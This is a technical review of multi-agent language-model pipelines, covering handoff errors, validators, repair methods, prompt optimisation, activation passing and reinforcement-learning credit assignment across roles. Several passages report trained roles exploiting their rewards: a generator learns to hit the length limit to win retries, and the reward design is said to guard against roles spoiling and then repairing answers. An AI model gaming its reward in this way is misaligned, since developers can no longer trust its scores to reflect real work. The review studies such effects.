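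A day later, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and report back. On an internal evaluation, Claude Opus 4 with Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Anthropic attributes most of the benefit to using more tokens, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many as a chat. Early versions failed when the lead agent gave subagents instructions that were too vague. When it told them to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

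The post's remedy for information lost on the way back is to have subagents save their full output to shared files and return a short reference, so the lead agent doesn't have to retell what they found. In the lighthouse pipeline, the searcher could save passage 5 and pass its file name along with the summary. This works if the answerer notices that the summary lacks Varga's place of study and opens the file, which it probably won't do if it has already settled on Cork.

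The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic wrote that tasks where agents need the same context, including most coding, were a bad fit for its design. Yan accepted subagents that only answer a narrow question. Neither post compares different kinds of message under controlled conditions.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) advises developers to start with one agent, since several typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for an equivalent task. It reports that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then got equivalent results by improving one agent's prompt. It recommends dividing work by the context each part requires. The agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already knows why the code looks as it does. The main exception is a role that checks finished work, which needs only the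 work and the criteria. The article also advises against assigning the planning and implementation of a feature to different agents. Later that year, however, Anthropic described a coding system with separate planner, generator and evaluator roles that passes context between sessions in structured files.

Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that by April 2026 systems of several agents worked at Cognition, provided that only one of them wrote. A separate reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each batch of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer does best when it shares no context with the coder, contrary to the 2025 principle that agents should share context. Yan thinks a short context makes the reviewer sharper, and that not knowing the instructions leads it to question them. When a cheap model asks a stronger one for advice, however, Cognition sends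 the whole context, because advice based on part of it can miss something important. This seems to conflict with the finding that strong models do worse when given a weak model's history, although an adviser only answers a question and doesn't continue the work.

Such designs also go out of date. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared its context limit. Anthropic's engineers added context resets to compensate, and they warn that such workarounds need rechecking as models improve.

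### Checking a message before the next role uses it

Another option is to test each output as soon as a role produces it. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, built a pipeline that writes a specification, a plan and a task list before it writes code. Its plans could be coherent and still refer to files or functions that did not exist in the project. They added a read-only step before each stage that searches the code for relevant files and conventions. After each stage, a validator checks the new document against the project, for example whether the files named in the plan exist and the required libraries are present. After the coding stage, the validator runs the project's tests.

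The pipeline ran on 32 feature requests with the model MiniMax-M2.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the code from 1 to 5. The average grade rose from 3.51 to 3.66 with both checks. It was 3.53 with only the search beforehand and 3.57 with only the validation afterwards. Median and average run times are hard to compare across designs, but in completed pairs the time rose from 24.0 to 37.2 minutes.

The evidence that these checks produce better code is thin. In a blinded comparison on six tasks, the version without checks got 19 votes, the version with checks got 8, and 33 votes were ties. The paper also reports a gain on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite from 56.5% to 58.2%, or about five issues. But the system tested there went straight to coding without a specification or plan, so the result doesn't show whether checking those handoffs helps.

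### Repairing one output instead of starting again

When a check fails, retrying only the last role takes little compute but doesn't help if its input was faulty, while restarting the whole run repeats work that was fine. *Dittany* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead keeps the results that pass. Before the run, a model turns the user's request into a graph of the results needed, showing the conditions each must meet and which results feed into others. The system checks results against these conditions as the run proceeds.

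The paper's example is a request for a seven-day family trip to three cities with a budget of $3,000. First, the role that researches accommodation and transport returns a truncated response. It had everything it needed, so running it again is enough. The paper calls this *action-level repair*. Then the role that assembles the itinerary combines $2,880 of lodging with $720 of transport, which is $600 over budget. Each record is valid, but no suitable lodging on the list fits within the $2,280 left after transport, so choosing again cannot help. *Graph-level repair* adds a new search for lodging and keeps the route and transport.

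In the lighthouse pipeline, a summary that dropped Graz would need action-level repair, and a search that stopped after passage 2 would need graph-level repair.

Sun and colleagues tested Dittany on 30 applications and 9,000 tasks. *Reflexion*, one of the methods they compared it with, has a model write a critique of its failed attempt and try again. *Iterative Rollback* returns to an earlier point and runs the rest again with new instructions. The token figures below come from Sun and colleagues' estimates.

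| Method | Tasks solved | Extra tokens compared with no repair |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 58.0% | – |
| Iterative Rollback | 58.2% | 36% |
| Reflexion | 63.5% | 56% |
| Dittany | 84.8% | 18% |

Two other repair methods did worse than no repair at all, at 48.4% and 50.4%, so adding supervision can spoil runs that would have succeeded. Dittany's checks found 79% of the failures, and 88% of its alarms were correct. A language model writes the conditions that the checks use, so if it leaves out one of the user's requirements, the checks will miss it too. Conditions such as a budget are easy to state, but it is harder to specify what a good summary must contain before anyone has found the answer.

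### Rewriting prompts from failed runs

Repair at run time fixes only one answer, but a better prompt could prevent the same mistake in later runs. Automatic prompt optimisers run the pipeline on example tasks, then have a model criticise the failures and rewrite the prompts. *GEPA*, a prominent one, has a model reflect on whole runs and evolves new prompts from earlier successful ones. The difficulty in a pipeline is determining which role's prompt to change. Chu, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentGrad* that existing methods either change every prompt or take them in turn, without testing whether a change to a given role would have made the run succeed.

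AgentGrad tests this by giving hints:

1. It runs the pipeline on the training tasks and collects the failures.
2. For each failure, it adds a hint to the last role's prompt and reruns that role. The hint draws on the correct answer or on requirements the answer must meet, with a description of the role.
3. If the final answer is still wrong, it removes the hint and gives one to the role before, then reruns everything from there. It continues backwards until a hint works or no roles remain.
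4. It now has two outputs from the rescued role for the same input, one without the hint and one with it. A model compares them and describes how the prompt should change to get the second.
5. Another model groups similar descriptions and turns each group into one general instruction, and a third edits the prompt.
6. The edit stays only if it raises the score on the failures it came from and then on a separate validation set. The pipeline runs without hints in both tests.

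Suppose the summariser leaves out that Varga studied in Graz. A hint to the answerer doesn't help, because the answerer sticks to the summary. If the summariser gets the hint instead, it writes "Varga studied in Graz", and the answerer gives the right answer. Comparing the two summaries might then suggest an instruction to include the fact the question asks for, even when the passage spends more words on something else.

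Let *r* be the score, *x* the task, *y* its correct answer, and Π<sup>(*n*)</sup> the pipeline with a hint in role *n*'s prompt. The method picks role

*n*\* = max { *n* : *r*(Π<sup>(*n*)</sup>(*x*), *y*) = *r*<sub>max</sub> }.

AgentGrad works backwards through the pipeline and edits the prompt of the latest role whose correction rescues the run, while failure attribution looks for the earliest step. Working backwards takes less computation because the earlier outputs need no rerun. But a hint containing the correct answer may lead the answerer to write "Graz" even though its summary mentions only Cork. AgentGrad would then edit the answerer's prompt and leave the summariser's unchanged. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they are looking for a correction that works, not for the role at fault. The validation step should reject an edit that only encourages guessing, but AgentGrad doesn't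 then return to the summariser.

AgentGrad outscored GEPA and the other methods tested on all five benchmarks, which include multi-hop questions, claim checking and mathematics. Compared with the next-best methods, it cut optimisation time by a factor of 2.5 and cost by 21.8% on average. It needs training tasks with known answers or checkable requirements. If no single hint can fix a failure, it sets that failure aside for the round, but such failures may be the ones that require two roles to change together.

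### Passing internal activations instead of text

All these measures pass text between roles. A more radical proposal is to pass a model's internal numbers instead. As a language model reads, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers for each token. The model stores some of them in a *key-value cache*, which it uses to write each new token. Normally the next role receives only text and has to compute its own numbers from it. If it receives the cache, it can continue as though it had read the upstream role's context itself.

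Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveyed eighteen such methods (this is a different Liu from the one who built the small text worlds). Some pass the cache, some pass *hidden states* (a layer's outputs), and others pass the numerical codes for the input tokens. The claimed advantages are speed and capacity. The sender doesn't have to write out a message for the receiver to read. One token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it can hold more than 40,000 and can reflect alternatives the model considered and rejected.

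In pipelines that answer questions, capacity is a weak reason to send a cache instead of text, because the answer almost always fits in a text message. Sending the full cache might help because the sender wouldn't have to choose which facts to pass on, but a full cache resembles a raw trace and probably has some of the same drawbacks.

Passing activations instead of text has considerable drawbacks. A developer needs access to the internals of both models, which in practice means running open models themselves. The models must share an architecture or have some way of translating between their activations. People cannot read the messages, so a developer can't see from one that Graz is missing, or paste in a corrected version to find out which role failed. Liu suggests using activations for intermediate steps between closely linked roles when speed matters, and text wherever people need to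 check the work.

*Learning to Communicate* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares text with a method that passes caches without any training. The table gives some of the results, including the worst. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, and MBPP+ contains short Python tasks.

| Model and test | One model | Text messages | Caches, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP+ | 64.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
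| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 42.4% | 44.9% | 36.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Across six tests and the three smallest models, caches beat text in 12 of 18 comparisons, tied in 2 and lost in 4. Many of these gaps are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the difference in the last row is two problems. Both pipelines also did much worse there than one model working alone. The tests supply the whole problem at the start, so they don't show whether a cache would preserve a fact that only the searcher had seen.

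A channel of this kind can break easily. *C2C*, a rival method, merges one model's cache into another's with a small network trained mainly on general instruction data. With C2C, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B solved none of the AIME problems. Yu and colleagues' method, DiffMAS, does train the last role lightly, using 210 mathematics problems for AIME. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 then rose to 76.7%, compared with 56.7% for untrained caches, but neither the text pipeline nor the single model in the comparison had received the same training.

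## Can a pipeline learn to coordinate from the final answer alone?

Better prompts, checks and repairs leave the models' weights unchanged, but a developer who can change the weights could train all the roles together on their shared task. Usually the only training material is a list of questions with their answers, because nobody has written ideal search plans and summaries for thousands of questions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, surveyed work up to September 2025 and found that most researchers trained a single planner. They judged that training a whole hierarchy of research roles end to end was not yet practical. The groups that have tried joint training have mostly used small models.

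### From a score to a change in the weights

Most of this training uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). An older method, PPO, needs a second model that learns to predict how well an attempt will score. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem with each other, which saves the memory the second model would take up, as Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*. For a pipeline, one round of training works like this:

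1. The program runs the whole pipeline several times on the same question, commonly eight. The runs differ because the models pick their tokens partly at random.
2. It gives each final answer its outcome reward, here 1 or 0.
3. It converts each score into an *advantage*, which measures how well the run did compared with the others in its group.
4. It attaches the run's advantage to everything that every role wrote in that run.
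5. It adjusts the weights so that outputs with positive advantages become more likely and outputs with negative ones less likely, and then starts again with the updated models.

For a group of *G* runs with scores *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of run *i* is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>G</sub>)) / std(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>G</sub>),

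where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight runs answer the lighthouse question correctly, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct run then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

To update the weights, let *ρ*<sub>i</sub> be the probability of an output under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. Training maximises the average of

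min( *ρ*<sub>i</sub> *A*<sub>i</sub>, clip(*ρ*<sub>i</sub>, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*<sub>i</sub> ),

where clip holds *ρ*<sub>i</sub> within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, raising a good output's probability by more than 20% in one round earns nothing extra, so a lucky run cannot change the model very much.

The pipeline learns nothing from a question if all eight runs fail, because every advantage is then zero. If each run has a 5% chance of success, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time (0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.66). The pipeline therefore has to be able to solve some of its training questions before this kind of training can improve it.

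### One score for every role

An outcome reward can assign credit wrongly, penalising a role that did its job or rewarding one that failed. When the summariser drops Graz and the answerer writes "Cork", the searcher gets −0.58 too, even though it found both passages. If the answerer guesses "Graz" from memory after the same bad summary, the summary gets +1.73.

Training can still work because the errors partly average out. Suppose the searcher finds both passages in half of all runs, the summariser then keeps Graz 60% of the time, and the answerer is right whenever the summary names Graz. Then 30% of runs succeed. A good search has an average advantage of +0.65 and a bad one −0.65, so training favours good searches overall, even though 40% of them are penalised. If the later roles were weaker, good searches would be penalised more often, and the searcher would need more runs to learn.

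Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows*, make the same complaint and penalize each role for the steps it got wrong. With this penalty, training several roles raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.03 points, compared with 2.83 points for training one role.

### A separate baseline for each role

Roles also differ in how often they run, which distorts their advantages. In a hypothetical pipeline, a verifier decides whether to search again. In five of eight runs, it calls the searcher once and the final answer is right. In the other three, it calls the searcher three times and the answer is wrong. The mean score over runs is 0.625, but only 5 of the searcher's 14 outputs (0.357) come from successful runs. If advantages are normalized by the mean and standard deviation over runs, the searcher's outputs have an average advantage of −0.55.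 Training would push the searcher away from most of what it writes, although the extra searches may only show that those runs had started badly.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, compute the mean μ<sub>k</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>k</sub> over the outputs of each role *k* separately:

*A*<sub>i,k</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>k</sub>) / σ<sub>k</sub>.

The searcher's advantages now average zero. Feng and colleagues also show that a common baseline, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, multiplies the typical squared size of a role's update by about

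(σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> + (μ<sub>k</sub> − μ)<sup>2</sup>) / σ<sup>2</sup>.

This factor is 1.29 for the searcher in the example, and exactly 1 when the searcher uses its own baseline. It grows without limit as a role's scores move away from the group's, and very large updates can badly damage a model.

The experiment used a search pipeline with a verifier, a searcher and an answerer. The table shows average scores over 16 attempts per question when each role has its own copy of Qwen2.5-7B.

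| Questions | One model, trained alone | Pipeline, common baseline | Pipeline, baseline per role |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 43.0 | 24.4 | 44.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 40.6 | 30.3 | 45.4 |
| MuSiQue | 17.8 | 8.3 | 19.4 |
| Average of seven sets | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

With the common baseline, the pipeline learned to stop calling the searcher. Training created this coordination failure, and the outcome reward did not reverse it.

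The overall improvement is smaller than that case suggests. Feng and colleagues report a 15.2% gain in search over the common baseline, which matches the ratio of the average scores across their four combinations of model size and sharing. Without the collapsed run, the gain is about 5%. Separate baselines also don't distinguish the searcher's contribution from the answerer's, since both still get the same score for the same run.

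### Search pipelines that trained together

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained MMOA-RAG, an early example, with a multi-role version of PPO. One copy of Llama-3-8B played three roles: a rewriter that split the question, a selector that picked documents by number, and a generator that wrote the answer. All three received the F1 score of the final answer as their reward, with small penalties for more than four sub-questions, badly formatted or repeated document numbers, and overlong answers.

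Before joint training, each role learned its job from examples. Joint training then raised exact match from 33.0% to 36.2% on HotpotQA and from 38.5% to 41.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The selector contributed very little. A pipeline without one reached 35.9% on HotpotQA after the same kind of training, because the generator had learned to ignore irrelevant documents by itself. Training the roles together can thus make one handoff unnecessary.

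A few months later, *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems* (2025) introduced MHGPO, which adapts group-relative advantages to search systems whose groups contain different kinds of output.

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes M-GRPO, a training method that gives each role its own model and does not rely on the final answer alone. A main agent plans and writes the answer, and a sub-agent searches the web and reports back, sometimes many times in one run. To keep the training batches the same size, the program randomly duplicates or drops sub-agent outputs until each run has eight. An output in an invalid format scores zero. Otherwise, the main agent's reward is 10% format and 90% correctness, while the sub-agent's is 10% format, 40% the main agent's correctness and 50% a language model's rating of the sub-agent's work. Hong and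 colleagues chose this mix because a sub-agent can do its job well in a run that fails elsewhere.

Hong and colleagues trained the agents in two stages. In the first, both agents practised on easy questions until they had learned the output formats. In the second, they worked on questions that the untrained system usually got wrong. For comparison, Hong and colleagues also ran a version in which the sub-agent was frozen during the second stage only. Both versions therefore began that stage with the same weights and the formats already learned, so any difference between them would reflect the quality of their answers rather than their formatting.

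Training both agents beat training only the main agent throughout the second stage on three web-research benchmarks, GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA. A single agent with all the search tools earned the lowest reward in the training curves. Hong and colleagues report only curves and a ranking, not scores, so it is hard to say how large the benefit is. Freezing the sub-agent removed the judged half of its reward as well as the shared outcome, so the comparison cannot show how much of the benefit came from sharing the outcome.

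### Three workflows and 36 training runs

The most careful test of a pure outcome reward is Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*. They trained three workflows:

- **Generator and evaluator.** A generator answers, and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with a critique. On mathematics, the generator gets up to three turns.
- **Voting.** Three voters answer independently, and an aggregator writes the final answer from theirs.
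- **Orchestrator and workers.** An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

The researchers trained each workflow on mathematics and on code, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They froze the models and trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, using either one adapter for all roles or a separate one for each kind of role. This gave 36 combinations of workflow, subject, model size and adapter setup. Each workflow ran eight times on each question, and every role in a run received the same reward of 1 or 0. Each role had its own baseline.

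All 36 improved on their untrained versions. A better test is whether joint training beats training one model alone to answer questions and then using it in every role. The table gives accuracy on mathematics for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model trained alone scored 49.9% with a single response.

| Workflow | Untrained | Trained, separate adapters | Trained, one adapter | Model trained alone, put in every role |
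|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7% | 57.6% | 50.5% | 48.4% |
| Voting | 31.2% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 32.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% | 58.5% |

Only the generator and evaluator clearly gained from training together, and only when they had separate adapters. On mathematics, they beat the model trained alone in the same structure at all three sizes. On code, they beat it at the two smaller sizes but did 9 points worse at 4 billion parameters.

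The aggregator and the synthesiser learned simple rules. When two voters agreed against a third, the aggregator chose the pair's answer in 177 of 199 cases. When the pair was wrong and the third voter was right, it chose the right answer in only 4 of 21 cases. When the synthesiser wrote only an answer, it copied the workers' most common answer in 536 of 538 cases.

The study also found that, among outputs that earned the full reward on mathematics, 25% of the voters' outputs, 36% of the workers' outputs and 30% of the generator's first attempts were wrong. Scoring each voter on its own answer raised Voting's peak from 50.9% to 56.0%, so the shared score had probably lowered its performance.

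### What the generator and evaluator learned

Each response on mathematics could be at most 5,120 tokens long. The 1.7-billion-parameter generator hit that limit in 3% of its first attempts before training and in 58% at the peak of training. It had learned to finish a first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and 89% of its finished attempts were correct.

The evaluator had learned to send unfinished work back. It rejected 99% of the wrong attempts that ran out of space before finishing, but only 15% of the wrong attempts that were complete. The generator then continued, and reached the right answer on 293 of the 808 unfinished attempts. None of the 67 complete but wrong attempts ended in a right answer, and no right answer became wrong. The untrained pair had gained almost nothing from its retries.

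The two roles learned to repair an incomplete intermediate state in this way without being told to. The evaluator's part is easy to replace, however. Zeng and colleagues swapped the evaluator for a rule that asks for a continuation whenever a response hits the limit. They also tested the model trained alone in three setups: with the same retries, with a single response as long as three turns, and with a majority vote over three separate responses. The table shows accuracy on mathematics.

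| System | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator and evaluator | 39.5% | 57.6% | 75.2% |
| Trained generator, fixed retry rule | 34.3% | 60.4% | 74.9% |
| Model trained alone, fixed retry rule | 33.3% | 55.9% | 73.3% |
| Model trained alone, one response of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| Model trained alone, majority of three responses | 36.9% | 57.8% | 74.0% |

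At the two larger sizes, the difference between the fixed rule and the trained evaluator is within the range of chance. At the smallest size, the evaluator adds about 5 points, mostly by solving the problems itself. In 344 of the 408 rescued runs at that size, it stated the right answer before the generator did.

The generator learned something that the model trained alone did not. With the same retry rule, it scored 4.5 points higher at 1.7 billion parameters, but at the other two sizes the difference was small enough to be chance.

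Much of the pipeline's advantage therefore came from getting around a length limit. At the two larger sizes, a single model did about as well as the pipeline when given a higher length limit or three attempts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the trained pair used about 7,500 tokens per problem, compared with 4,100 for the long single response.

It is also unclear whether the lesson would carry over to other kinds of unfinished work. Without any model, a program can detect that a response stopped at the limit, but there is no such sign when a searcher returns passage 2 and omits passage 5.

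### Why one shared adapter learns slowly

Separate adapters learned faster than a shared adapter in nearly every matched pair, and on mathematics they reached a higher peak in eight of nine pairs. The shared adapter learned more slowly because of a detail in the training formula.

Each output's contribution to the update, called its *gradient*, is an average over its tokens. In the Voting workflow with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens and the voters' averaged 2,241. The gradients of individual tokens can point in different directions, and they presumably cancel out more in a long output than in a short one. The aggregator accounted for one in four calls but 76% to 90% of the shared gradient, so most of each update trained the model to count votes rather than to solve problems. On code, where both roles wrote outputs of similar length, the aggregator's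 share was 15% to 33%.

Zeng and colleagues then weighted each output by the average length of its role's outputs. With this weighting, the shared adapter reached 90% of the gain in 136 steps instead of 281, close to the 109 steps that separate adapters took. It peaked at 49.2%, then lost 14.5 points as training continued.

### Why separate adapters get worse after their peak

Separate adapters have the same problem. With 1.7-billion-parameter models, voting peaked at 50.9% after 190 steps and fell to 40.7% by step 300. With 4-billion-parameter models, it fell from 68.1% to 54.9%. The orchestrator and workers also declined at both sizes.

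The cause seems to be the number of weight updates. The training program updates an adapter once for every 512 outputs. The aggregator writes 512 outputs per step, so its adapter gets one update. The three voters share an adapter and together write 1,536 outputs, so theirs gets three. After the peak, the voters' choice of words became increasingly random, and more of their responses hit the length limit. The aggregator showed no such change.

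A single generator with no workflow also declined when it was given three updates per step and scored on its own answers, so the handoffs did not cause the decline. When Zeng and colleagues merged the voters' three updates into one, Voting kept improving and reached 60.9% at step 470, better than any result in the first table. The model trained alone peaked at 53.9% when it trained for longer. The ranking of the three workflows therefore depends partly on optimiser settings, and a developer could easily conclude that the roles cannot cooperate when the problem is a bad setting.

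Zeng and colleagues trained each combination once, with one random seed, so differences of a few points between workflows may be noise. They also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same problems on which they reported its score. After they corrected for this, the generator and evaluator beat the strongest single-model alternative by 3.2 points at 0.6 billion parameters and 2.1 points at 1.7 billion, but lost to it by 1.1 points at 4 billion. The models were small, and larger ones may have less to gain from retries.

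None of the roles used tools or searched for documents. In these workflows, a bad message could waste a role's effort but could not cut off its only access to a fact, so the study does not show whether an outcome reward would teach a summariser to keep Graz. The search pipelines are closer to that situation, but their gains are in final scores, which can rise because the messages improved or because the last role learned to do without them.

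## Can a role be rewarded for passing on usable evidence?

To train a searcher or summariser to pass on better messages, researchers need to score those messages separately from the final answer.

### Checking whether the evidence is there

The method that takes the least compute is to check whether the text contains the reference answer. In *SIGHT* (2026), a search model copies its useful findings into a marked part of its output. If the final answer is wrong but that part contains the reference answer, the run still earns a reward of 0.2.

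Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, compared a string check with two scores that need annotated evidence. They generated 14,000 questions from facts in Wikipedia and recorded the sub-questions behind each one and the passages that answer them. *Coverage* is the share of sub-questions whose passages the searches have found. A stricter version gives no credit for a sub-question until the searches have covered the ones it depends on. Searches for the lighthouse question, which has two sub-questions (who the designer was and where that person studied), would score as follows.

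| Retrieved so far | String check | Coverage | Coverage with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 2, which names Varga as the designer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passage 5, which says that Varga studied in Graz | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both passages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An unrelated passage about trams in Graz | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The string check gives full credit to the passage about trams and none to the passage that names the designer, which the next search needs. It still worked fairly well as a reward for a single search agent built on Qwen3-4B. The agent's F1 on MuSiQue was 24.9% when it learned from final answers alone, 27.2% with credit from the string check and 28.8% with credit for coverage. The corresponding figures on HotpotQA were 53.7%, 59.1% and 58.9%.

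Rewarding coverage raised average F1 over seven question sets from 51.3% to 54.3% when training credited the query that found the evidence, but only to 52.6% when it credited the whole run.

### Paying the searcher only if the answerer can use its evidence

Evidence can contain the answer and still be of no use to the role that reads it. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee describe DAC (Divide and Cooperate), a method for training a searcher and an answerer together. The answerer may abstain by writing "unknown" if it cannot find the answer in the documents, and this decision affects the searcher's reward. Let *s* be 1 if the evidence is sufficient, *v* be 1 if the answerer abstains and *a* be 1 if its answer is right, with each 0 otherwise. The rewards are

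*r*<sub>searcher</sub> = *s* (1 − *v*)

*r*<sub>answerer</sub> = *s* *a* + (1 − *s*) *v*.

| Evidence | Answerer | Searcher's reward | Answerer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Answers rightly | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Answers wrongly | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Answers | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Abstains | 0 | 1 |

A searcher that returns both lighthouse passages keeps its reward when the answerer writes "Cork". If it returns only passage 2, the answerer earns its reward by writing "unknown". The third row is a compromise, because the searcher loses its reward despite finding the answer. Park and colleagues want this penalty because it should steer the searcher towards evidence that the current answerer can read.

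To save computation during training, a program counts the evidence as sufficient if any retrieved document contains the reference answer or if the answerer gets the answer right. The searcher therefore also earns a reward of 1 when its search fails but the answerer correctly guesses "Graz".

The searcher can search up to four times. During training, the answerer runs after every search, and each search earns the difference between the searcher's reward after it and before it. If the first query finds passage 2 and the second finds passage 5, the first earns 0 and the second earns 1. The searcher trains with PPO, which also credits an action with later rewards, so the first query gets some credit for the second's reward. A search earns −1 if it adds confusing documents that make the answerer abstain when it had answered before.

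### When abstaining pays too well

An answerer can learn to abstain too often. Suppose it thinks the evidence is sufficient with probability *q*, and would then answer correctly with probability *c*. Answering earns *qc* on average, and abstaining earns 1 − *q*, so answering pays better only if

*q* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

An answerer that reads well (*c* = 0.9) should answer whenever *q* is above 0.53, while a weak one (*c* = 0.3) should answer only when *q* is above 0.77. A weak answerer therefore abstains on much of the difficult evidence and gets little practice at reading it. Each time it abstains, the searcher also loses its reward for finding that evidence.

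The remedy is to add distracting documents. For each sufficient set, the program appends three low-ranked search results for the same question and trains the answerer on both versions. The longer set still contains the answer, so the answerer gets no reward for abstaining on it.

Park and colleagues analyse this with a model in which each set of evidence has a difficulty between 0 and 1, and the answerer answers whenever the difficulty is at or below a threshold. In the simplest case, insufficient evidence is spread evenly over the scale with weight α, ordinary sufficient evidence sits at 0, and evidence with added distractors sits at 1 with weight γ. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 gains γ*c* but loses α, because the answerer no longer abstains on insufficient evidence. Without distractors, the best policy is to answer only the easiest cases. With enough distractors that γ*c* exceeds α,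 the best policy in this model is never to abstain. The analysis holds the answerer's skill fixed and does not prove that training reaches either policy.

### What DAC gained

Park and colleagues tested DAC, with abstention turned off, on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, a small multi-hop set called Bamboogle, and three sets of mostly single-fact questions. They scored answers by exact match. Search-R1, a baseline, is a single model that searches and answers in one stream of text. DART is one model with separate adapters for reasoning and for using tools.

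| System | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven sets, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of seven sets, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.5% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| DART | 39.9% | 15.7% | 40.3% | 45.6% |
| DAC | 43.2% | 19.0% | 42.3% | 47.2% |

Both roles seem to have improved. With Qwen2.5-7B, an AI judge found enough evidence in DAC's search results for 58.2% of questions, compared with 54.3% for Search-R1. When DAC's answerer read Search-R1's documents, it scored 41.0%, above Search-R1's own 39.6%. DAC's lead is modest, though. In a rerun on Qwen3-8B that gave both DAC and DART the preliminary training DART normally uses, DAC scored 46.1% and DART 45.2%.

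Training without the distracting documents lowered Qwen3-8B's average by 2.6 points. Rewarding the searcher for a correct final answer lowered the average by 1.6 points, and rewarding it for the string check alone lowered the average by 2.2. But more than half of the 2.2-point drop comes from Bamboogle, where the difference was 11 questions out of 125. The evidence for training with distractors is therefore stronger than the evidence for letting the answerer's refusal cancel the searcher's reward.

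Abstaining could also be useful after training. When Park and colleagues forced the Qwen3-8B answerer to answer questions on which it had abstained, it got 10.9% of them right, compared with 53.8% of the others. A pipeline could respond to "unknown" by searching again instead of passing a guess to the user.

DAC's searcher passes on the raw documents, so these experiments do not test whether a role can learn to summarise without losing the answer. The same idea could extend to a summariser, which would be penalised only when the answer is in the passages it read but missing from its summary.

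### Paying for each turn's improvement

M-ASK, the system in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, has a summariser. A planner first writes a list of sub-questions with answers from memory. In each later turn, a searcher writes a query, the summariser extracts evidence from the results, and an updater adds the evidence to the list or uses it to replace an entry. The answerer sees only the original question and the list.

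During training, the answerer writes a temporary answer *a*<sub>t</sub> after every turn *t*. The planner earns the F1 of its first answer, and the answerer earns the F1 of each answer it writes. The searcher, summariser and updater all earn the improvement,

*r*<sub>t</sub> = F1(*a*<sub>t</sub>) − F1(*a*<sub>t−1</sub>).

Suppose the planner's first guess is "Cork". The first turn establishes that Varga designed the lighthouse, but the answer is still wrong, so all three roles earn 0. In the second turn, the searcher finds passage 5. If the summariser keeps Graz, the answer becomes right and all three earn 1. If it drops Graz, all three earn 0, including the searcher. This reward shows which turn helped, but it doesn't separate the searcher's contribution from the summariser's. The gains over a run add up to the last answer's F1 minus the first answer's, so the roles can't cheat by spoiling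 an answer and then repairing it.

When every role learned from the final F1 instead of from rewards for each turn, M-ASK's average fell by 15.2 points on multi-hop questions and by 3.9 on single-fact ones. Removing the summariser and updater, so that whole documents accumulated in the context, lowered the multi-hop average by only 2.9 points.

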